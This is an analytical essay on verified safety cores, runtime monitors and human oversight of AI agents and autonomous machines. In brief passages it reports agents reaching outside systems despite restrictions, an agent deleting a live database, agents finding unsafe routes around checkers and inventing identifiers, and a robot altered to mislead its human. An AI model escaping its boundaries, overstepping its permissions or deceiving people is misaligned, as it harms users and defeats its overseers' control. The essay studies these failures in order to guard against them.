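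Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to apply the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small framework. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, and tests with both permitted and forbidden requests produced only permitted effects.

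The guarantee requires every effect the agent can have on the outside world to pass through the verified boundary. The theorem assumes this condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity and which is the hospital core's "no route around" premise. The theorem doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so they also recommend running the agent in an isolated environment. In 2026, agents at more than one company reached outside systems despite restrictions meant to prevent it.

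Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable model doesn't weaken their guarantee. That is true of the theorem, but effect exclusivity is a claim about a real computer. As agents get better at exploring the systems they run on, they may find gaps that no earlier agent found.

The guarantee also gets weaker as the allowed actions get broader. The core can check a specific action, such as "refund up to 100 euros" when that is the only way to spend money. But checking "run any command" would require predicting what an arbitrary program will do, which no general method can always do. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. Coding agents usually need to run general commands, so some of the most widely used agents are a poor fit.

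Moon and Varshney used Anthropic's Claude models to write the specifications and proofs, and they report a failure that would matter in a hospital. In one comparison run, the AI could see the program's code while it wrote the specification. The template had a field for a kind of action that this program didn't perform in the expected form, and the AI left the field empty. The rule about that field then held automatically, just as "every patient in room 9 has had her medicine" is true when room 9 is empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three checks designed to catch weak ones. Moon and Varshney conclude that they need another check to catch rules that hold only because they apply to nothing.

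They exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the guarantee because these depend on the meaning of what the model writes. They recommend other methods for these areas, including training and testing the model.

### The verifier tax

Blocking an agent's bad actions doesn't ensure that it completes its tasks. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests and gets the right result for 25, but skips a required step, such as confirming the customer's identity, in 24 of those. A core that blocks every such shortcut prevents the 24 unsafe successes. But unless the agent goes back, completes the skipped steps and finishes the work, there is still only one safe success, and the other 99 requests remain unfulfilled even though the core has met its specification.

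Sah and colleagues measured both on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. They tested two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements:

- The model acts directly.
- The model plans, acts and checks its own proposals.
- The model does the same, but the checking step also has the company's rules.

With 165 tasks run three times each, this made 2,970 episodes. When the checker rejected a proposal, the model could try again up to three times. After a third rejection, the software carried out the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, but a real safety system should never do it.

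The checker intercepted up to 94.1% of rule-breaking actions, but the agents completed only 0% to 5.3% of tasks both correctly and safely. Blocking can't be the main cause of that low rate, because safe success was just as rare without a checker, at 0% to 2.6%. Dantas and colleagues call the gap between blocking and safe success the "verifier tax" and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes. Sah and colleagues use "tax" differently, for the extra length and computation that checking adds. Agents with a checker processed 2 to 2.8 times as much text.

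The 94.1% is for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with another result from the same setting. Unsafe successes fell only from 21.2% of episodes without a checker to 20.9% with a checker that had the rules. A checker that stopped nearly all violations should have reduced them much more. The likely explanation is that most violations involved customer or order numbers the model had made up, which a language model reading the request can't easily distinguish from real ones. A separate program later found made-up numbers in 93.7% of that model's shop episodes.

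A formal core could probably solve this problem. Sah and colleagues propose a simple program that rejects any request containing an identifier that didn't come from an earlier database lookup. The program wouldn't need to judge anyone's meaning or intentions. But it would turn many unsafe successes into failures, and the agent would still have to learn to look up the identifier.

Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study that nobody has independently repeated. Both models are also far weaker than the best models of 2026, which may recover from a rejection much more often. The study had no logical checker, so it can't show how well one would work.

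One response is to guide the agent instead of only refusing its actions. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the checker reviews the whole conversation before each reply, tracks the progress of each request, and gives the agent corrective instructions. Since this checker is also a language model, its guidance is not proven correct.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold Automated Reasoning checks, which use logic to compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) illustrates them with rules for approving mortgages. A language model translates the policy into variables, such as the down payment and the credit score, and logical rules that connect them. The customer can read the rules in structured English, correct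 them and test them on sample questions.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. By default, all the translations must agree. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true together, then compares the result with the policy and returns one of these findings:

- Valid: The conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.
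- Invalid: The premises and the policy rule the conclusion out.
- Satisfiable: The conclusion could be true or false, depending on something the exchange leaves open.
- Impossible: The premises contradict the policy.

Three further findings cover text that is ambiguous, too complex, or outside the policy's vocabulary.

A park's admission rules show what the solver adds. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, imagine a visitor over 65 who has $35.40 and wants to come in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. The chatbot tells her that she can't afford it. With the 40% discount for seniors, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay

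(37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75

which is 35 cents too much. But the park also sells credits, each worth $1 at the gate, for 60 cents. Using them reduces her discount to 25%, so admission with the fee comes to $38.125. If she buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, the total with tax is

(9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34

and she can get in. The check returns "satisfiable", with one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't. Two Claude models of the time, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

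Automated Reasoning checks only report findings, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so they are not a formal ethical core as they stand. The customer's own software has to decide whether to block the answer, have the model rewrite it or ask the user for more information. A "valid" finding also covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student says he can submit his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

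AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the "up to 99%" figure. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) more specifically claims up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". None of these announcements explains how AWS measured accuracy.

The paper, written mostly by AWS staff, reports a test with 1,131 statements that follow from a policy and 558 that don't:

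| Method | Correct statements approved (of 1,131) | Other statements approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that all agree | 169 | 10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 |

In the strictest setting, the paper reports a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrongful approvals. A check that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The paper's check was right in 42.4% of all decisions and recognised only 14.9% of the correct statements.

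The check's caution is useful when a wrong approval is dangerous, since it made about a fifth as many wrong approvals as Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. But it also approved far fewer statements, and the error rates among approved statements were much closer, at 5.6% for the check and 7.3% for Sonnet. The check's errors probably come mainly from translation, the weak point of machine-written specifications, because the solver follows fixed rules.

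If a company had a person review everything the strictest setting didn't approve, that person would still review about nine statements in ten. AWS would rather have the chatbot use the feedback to improve its answer, which might greatly reduce that number. These figures all come from the vendor, and a buyer would learn more from an independent test on its own documents.

AWS is also automating corrections to the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes how a customer can write tests and let the system work out which changes would make the policy pass them. This saves time, but *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which presents a different translation system, warns against using that system's output in safety-critical applications unless an independent expert in formal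 methods has reviewed it.

### Which harms fit rules over actions

A formal core is well suited to controlling spending, access and deletion, because its rules need only a typed request and a few reliable records. A hospital could allow its office agent to pay a bill only if the month's total stays within the budget, to open a patient's file only if that patient is on the agent's list, and to delete a file only if another copy exists. A ban on deletions during a change freeze would have stopped the Replit agent from deleting a live database, provided that all its deletions went through the core.

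Some harms result from a series of steps that each look harmless. Suppose the agent may delete original records that have a backup, and may delete backups more than a month old. It deletes a patient's original record in March and the old backup in May. The rules allow both deletions, but no copy of the record is left. The core can prevent this if it keeps track of the copies and blocks any deletion that would remove the last one.

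*Tether* (2026) applies this approach to agents, using a policy engine that tracks earlier actions. A language model tries to prove in Lean that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to a forbidden state. *Tether* reports proofs of seven such properties for the policy in its experiments, covering sequences of any finite length. It also describes writing a realistic policy as tedious and error-prone, though stating a property to check can be simpler. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of most runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences, and they rank safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.

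Other harms depend on meaning. If the agent sends a message to a patient, the typed form might be

SendMessage(recipient: patient 12, text: "…")

A core can check that patient 12 has agreed to receive messages and that it isn't the middle of the night, but it can check whether a message is true only if someone has formalised the facts it refers to. Automated Reasoning checks can test statements against a dosage table or a visiting policy, but they can't test "most people feel much better after this operation", which may be accurate for young patients but false for this one.

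Manipulation is even harder to restrain, because every statement can be true. An agent might mention the benefits of an operation in each message and leave out the risks, or answer a worried patient so reassuringly over several weeks that she stops calling her doctor. Unlike the refunds, these messages have no running total to limit. Someone who reads a month's messages together may notice the pattern, and probably has a better chance than a supervisor who approves them one at a time.

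## Who answers for harm when no person made the decision?

At two in the morning, the hospital robot gives a patient a painkiller. She has already taken tablets from her own handbag, and she dies. The core had a valid proof that the dose was permissible. Nobody approved it, because the hospital trusted the core and no longer has anyone supervising the robots at night. Her daughter wants someone to answer for the death, which can mean any of four things:

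- Someone explains what happened and why.
- Someone pays compensation.
- Someone takes the blame.
- Someone with the power to change the system changes it.

If a nurse had given the dose, the daughter would probably have gone to the nurse for an explanation, and perhaps to blame her, and to the hospital for everything else. Because a robot gave it, she can turn only to the hospital and the robot's records.

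### What a proof log can supply

A core can save every proof it finds, together with the facts it used. In simplified form, the entry for this dose might be:

- Rule: A patient may have 0.1 milligrams per kilogram if she has had no other painkiller in the past six hours.
- Facts: Patient 12 weighs 60 kilograms. The hospital has no record of another painkiller.
- Verdict: Permitted(give patient 12 a dose of 6 milligrams).

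In some ways this is a better explanation than a nurse could give. It doesn't depend on memory, and it contains the core's actual grounds for allowing the dose, whereas people sometimes justify a decision with reasons they thought of later. Investigators can also use it to find the fault directly, because it shows that the core treated "no record of another painkiller" as "no other painkiller". But only people can explain why the people who wrote the rule overlooked painkillers carried in handbags, or why nobody asked the patient what she had taken.

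Winfield, Michael and colleagues recommend in *Machine Ethics* that machines carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder to securely log their inputs, outputs and decisions. A machine that reasons about ethics would also log each ethical decision. It would start work on probation, during which a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society might review every such decision. Afterwards, investigators would look only at accidents and near misses. The panel would need the raw sensor readings as well as the proofs. Someone outside the company should probably hold a copy of these records too, because Cruise's leaders volunteered so little about their taxi.

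The log also helps with the other three demands, but only as evidence. If the bed scale was wrong, its manufacturer may owe the daughter money. If the hospital records who approved each rule, as Arkin's governor would record who overrode a constraint, the log can help identify who approved the rule, but it can't show whether that person was careless. It can also identify the premise that needs changing, but someone must have the authority to change it.

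### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be to blame for some harms. People normally hold someone responsible only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet both conditions, because the machine does what its maker built it to do. But some machines change their own rules as they learn, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either one, and he called the result a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines.

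Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The commander sent it out but did not choose this target. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame either of them for a truly autonomous machine's choice, and pointless to punish the machine, which can't suffer. He also held that a war is just only if someone can answer for the people it kills, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. The commander's position is realistic. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where.

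A formal ethical core narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because its rules stay the same until a person changes them. If Sparrow's aircraft had had a core that forbade attacks on surrendering soldiers, it could have bombed them only because of some identifiable failure. Perhaps the cameras missed the white flag, the formula for "surrendered" was too narrow, or the aircraft could bypass the core. Engineers worked on each of those parts, and a commander chose to rely on them.

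But even when we can identify a failure, there may be nobody to blame for it. In the hospital, a committee of nine approved the dosing rule, an engineer translated it into logic, and a contractor built the drug database. Each may have done a reasonable job. This problem long predates robots, and political theorists call it the problem of many hands.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016 that a death with nobody to blame isn't always a moral scandal. Engineers build bridges to a standard that covers all but the rarest storms. Somebody who ignores the standard is to blame if the bridge collapses, but people accept that nobody is to blame when an extraordinary storm destroys a bridge that met it. Regulators could similarly set a tolerable failure rate for a machine. This works reasonably well for bridges, partly because the people who set the standard also drive across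 them. With weapons, one side would decide how many people on the other side could be wrongfully killed without anyone having to answer for it.

### Control without a supervisor

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, published in 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions under which people remain in control of a machine that acts by itself:

- Tracking: The machine responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
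- Tracing: At least one person in the history of its design and use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine. The tracing condition comes from a theory of responsibility that also explains why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash. She may be unable to steer when she crashes, but she was in control when she started drinking. In the same way, a chief pharmacist might approve the robot's rules in March and be responsible for a dose in June. A night supervisor who approves everything without understanding the robot wouldn't meet the tracing condition, even though she is present when it gives the dose.

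This account is therefore more compatible with the weaker substitution claim than its title suggests. A core may even help with tracing, since the pharmacist can read its rules but can't read the inside of a neural network. The robot in the example still fails the tracking condition, because the patient's own tablets were a good reason to withhold the dose and the core had no way to respond to that reason. The account is less compatible with the stronger substitution claim, because if no person chooses or reviews the rules, there may be nobody to trace an outcome to.

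Compensation is easier to arrange, because the law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. New liability rules in the European Union treat software as a product and cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which could include a proof log. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a company can't escape liability just by proving that its robot met the company's own specification.

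This doesn't require a person to supervise each action. It also gives companies and insurers a financial reason to make machines safer, and they have more power to do so than a night nurse. It works best where victims can sue. If an autonomous weapon destroys a family's house in a foreign war, the family will usually have no insurer to claim from and no court that will hear the case. Even a generous payment doesn't provide an explanation or an apology.

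### The moral crumple zone

A common argument for keeping a human supervisor is that somebody will then be responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that this person may become a "moral crumple zone", her term in a 2019 paper for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

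One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them.

A supervisor who has to approve a machine's actions within seconds is in a similar position. Her signature makes it easy to find someone to blame, but it provides none of the other three things.

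### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in late 2019. It reconstructed what the software did before the impact:

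| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Carried on at about 44 miles an hour |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Carried on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then an unknown object, several times over | Carried on |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Carried on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
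| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Found that it could no longer steer round her, and waited |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Started to slow down gently and sounded an alert |

Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the 39-mile-an-hour impact and braked after it.

The sensors detected Herzberg more than 100 metres away. But Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, so the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore treated her as a newly detected object each time, and failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

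Uber's engineers had deliberately made the software wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms had been a problem. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would slow down gently and alert the driver. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing about 43 miles an hour and had some 22 metres left. A rough calculation suggests that if it had braked then at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 miles an hour, a speed that most pedestrians survive. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with that system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

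NTSB investigators found that Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

Investigators also criticised Uber. The company had no safety division. It had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number to one. An in-car camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB listed three of Uber's failures as contributing factors: poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of its drivers, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when a machine usually works. It blamed all three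 on an inadequate safety culture. It added that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had done too little to oversee such tests.

Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. So the NTSB explained the crash, largely from the car's data, while Uber paid compensation and Vasquez took the legal blame. She had no power to change the software, but Uber did, and after the crash it removed the one-second wait and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

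Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits this case only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and was not doing her clearly defined job, so she deserved at least some of the blame. But the people who programmed the delay into the software and those who removed the second driver faced no charges.

The crash is a problem for anyone who relies on action-time oversight. A trained person was in the car only to prevent such a death, and a long run of uneventful drives had made her less likely to do so. Her presence may also have made the car more dangerous, because Uber could accept software that hesitated in an emergency if it expected her to step in.

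The case is just as awkward for advocates of a formal core. A prover that checked the software against its designers' rules, including the one-second wait, might have found no error, as at Warsaw. Taking Vasquez out of the car would have spared her a conviction, but Herzberg would still have died. It is hard to see who would then have faced charges, since the prosecutor found no case against the company.

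### An ethical robot with one line changed

When we blame someone for an accident, we assume that everyone wanted the machine to behave well. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, looked at what happens if someone doesn't. They used two Nao robots, 60-centimetre-tall humanoids, in a guessing game. A red one played a human, and a blue one was her assistant. The "human" had to move onto one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant knew, and it could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point to either one. The "human" always followed the assistant's advice.

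About once a second, the assistant predicted where both robots would end up after each of its five options. It then gave each of them a score

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone two metres away from it scores almost exactly 1. The assistant chose the option with the highest value, and the three experiments differed only in the line of code that defined this value:

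| Assistant | Value of an outcome | If the "human" heads for the wrong button | If the "human" heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the correct one | Does nothing |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the correct one itself | Goes to the correct one itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Does nothing | Points to the wrong one |

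Adding a minus sign was enough to turn a helpful, ethical robot into an aggressive one that cheated the person it worked for, even though it gained nothing by cheating. Both robots needed the same abilities, because each had to predict what the person would do and represent what would be good or bad for her.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring each robot to check its ethical rules against a secure server and stop working if they don't match. They doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering can't prevent the misuse of robots, that preventing it requires regulation and legislation, and that human beings must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour.

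The experiments were small and used a simulated human that treated everything the assistant said as true, and they show only how easy the change was. The argument also applies to some cores more than others. A core that predicts outcomes for people contains exactly what a malicious designer would want, while one that caps refunds at 1,000 euros a day contains very little they could use, and tampering with it only removes the cap. The danger for the hospital is that someone could replace its moral code with a worse one and the log would still be in order. Tamper-proof hardware could stop a thief from doing this, but not the robot's owner, if the owner is entitled to approve new rules.

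### Does the law demand a human?

Legislators and military planners have mostly insisted on some human role, but they differ on when a person has to be involved.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many uses in medicine, employment and law enforcement. Developers must build these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as appropriate, to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

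These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review that month, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the act lists as high-risk in themselves, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A care robot that counts as a medical device probably falls in the second group.

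Article 14 requires action-time oversight by people, so a formal core alone could not satisfy it, however good its proofs. This requirement contradicts even the weaker substitution claim. But a person doesn't have to approve each dose. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a hospital might comply by having a few trained people who can monitor all its robots and stop any of them. A core could make their job manageable by blocking the clearest mistakes. People are bad at monitoring reliable machines, though, so it would be open to dispute whether such oversight is "effective".

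The AI Act does not apply to weapons used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It binds the department but is not an act of Congress. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this doesn't mean manual control of the weapon, since a commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

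The directive therefore permits a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody watching. A core could enforce some of the directive's conditions, such as keeping the weapon to the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator, much as the original hospital robots had to consult their overseers. But a core can't supply the commander's judgement. It also can't replace the realistic tests the directive requires, or the senior officials who must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive is compatible with a limited form of the weaker substitution claim and rules out the stronger one.

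At the United Nations, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately.

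There is no new treaty for a core to satisfy, but the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to any others. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, gives some idea of what an instrument might contain. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and includes measures that a core could help to enforce, such as limits on target types and on the area, duration and number of attacks. Under the draft, a weapon's software should not be able to make significant changes to its mission without a human. The weapon should also have either a way for someone to deactivate it in time or a mechanism to deactivate or destroy itself, so this measure may not need a person when the weapon acts.

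Other parts of the draft rule out relying on a core alone. A human must assess the legal obligations, particularly as they apply to how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions throughout the weapon's life, because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. This rules out blaming the machine itself, one answer to Sparrow's problem, but it doesn't settle which person is to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) still lists the erosion of accountability among the risks of such weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, was more cautious, writing that some people want new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps" in the law, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

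The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia agreed that human control matters, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

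The states have also not agreed on when a human has to exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked them whether a person could in some situations exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects and attacks a target. Turkey's delegate put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the experts' talks. On that reading, a commander could assess before launch whether an attack would be lawful, set the limits and leave an ethical core to enforce them, but she would still have to answer for an attack hours later on a target she had never seen.

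## How can proof and human judgement divide the work?

A commander who sets limits before launch and leaves a formal core to enforce them divides the work between judgement and proof. How well this division works depends on which decisions the person makes and whether she has the time and information to make them. Engineers have the most experience with an arrangement in which a small, trusted program can take over from a controller that nobody can verify.

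### A backup that can always take over

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a monitor checks every command from the primary controller, which can be a neural network or even a person. If a command would take the machine beyond the point where a simple backup controller, which might only brake, could still rescue it, the backup takes over. In one of their examples, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. If a car can slow down by a metres per second every second, and the wall is d metres away, the car can still stop at any speed v for which

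v² ≤ 2 × a × d

Suppose a is 8, the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the monitor checks once a second. The car is still safe, because 400 is less than 480. The primary controller proposes holding the car's speed. A second later the car would be 10 metres from the wall, and 400 is more than 160, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes. After a second of braking, the car is doing 12 metres per second with 14 metres left, and 144 is less than 224. The car starts in the safe range, and both the allowed commands and the backup's braking keep it there. Like the proof about the refund desk's daily total, this argument doesn't depend on the primary controller's objective.

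Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change the primary controller, and the proof doesn't get harder as that controller becomes more complex. This is a big advantage if the controller is an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine differs significantly from the model. For example, the car can't slow down by 8 metres per second every second on ice. They also say that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. If the controller were reckless, even a perfect monitor would keep making the car brake, and it would never arrive. A car that avoids every collision may still run out of charge, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a high-level command leaves the car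 able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

Someone also has to decide when the primary controller gets control back. Some designs return it as soon as the machine is safe again, while others keep the backup in charge until a stated condition is met. A hospital could make a nurse's approval that condition. The monitor would react within milliseconds, faster than the nurse could. She could then gather information the monitor can't get, by looking at the patient and asking questions. She could take her time, because the robot would already be in a safe state.

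### The F-16 that pulls itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot in an American F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

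Earlier ground collision systems only warned the pilot. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when there is no real danger, and pilots learn to ignore it. An automatic system doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait to act until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash. This is partly why it causes fewer false alarms.

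Griffin and colleagues list three requirements, in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions: it must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

A higher requirement overrides a lower one, so the system's purpose, preventing ground collisions, comes last. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL project, documents an open-source version and explains why. A system that acted on a faulty sensor reading might fly a healthy aircraft into the ground, so it switches itself off when it can't confirm its readings. And if it kept interrupting normal flying, pilots would turn it off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the developers concluded early on that the system had to be "nuisance free".

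The system decides when to take control by repeating these steps:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a roll to wings level and then a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.
3. It scans the terrain ahead, divides it into strips and keeps the highest point in each.
4. If the predicted path touches the terrain, it starts the recovery.

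The comparison needs a safety margin, because a recovery that begins only when its own path already meets the ground begins too late.

The recovery starts automatically, but the pilot can override it, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), an article sponsored by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The recovery commands can cancel the pilot's ordinary stick movements, which helps if he has slumped against the stick. The default therefore protects a pilot who has passed out, while a conscious pilot who knows that the map is wrong can still overrule the system.

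Auto GCAS has the opposite default to the hospital core. The core blocks an action unless it can prove the action permissible, while Auto GCAS intervenes only when it predicts with high confidence that the pilot is about to crash. The difference makes sense, because a trained pilot is usually right and an unnecessary intervention in a fighter can be dangerous. But it means that Auto GCAS will let some crashes happen. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the US military is already flight-testing F-16s that an AI can fly, with a person on the loop. An AI pilot might justify different priorities. It wouldn't switch off a protective system out of annoyance, so the system's designers would have less reason to rank "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

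The safety record is good, but it isn't a proof. Before the Air Force adopted the system, its research laboratory flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If real emergencies resembled the tests, this record would give 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 recoveries. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it. The laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin claims at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That is about one aircraft saved a year, so a person whose only job was to watch for such dives would go years with almost nothing to do. The US Navy has decided to install the system on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation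 Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

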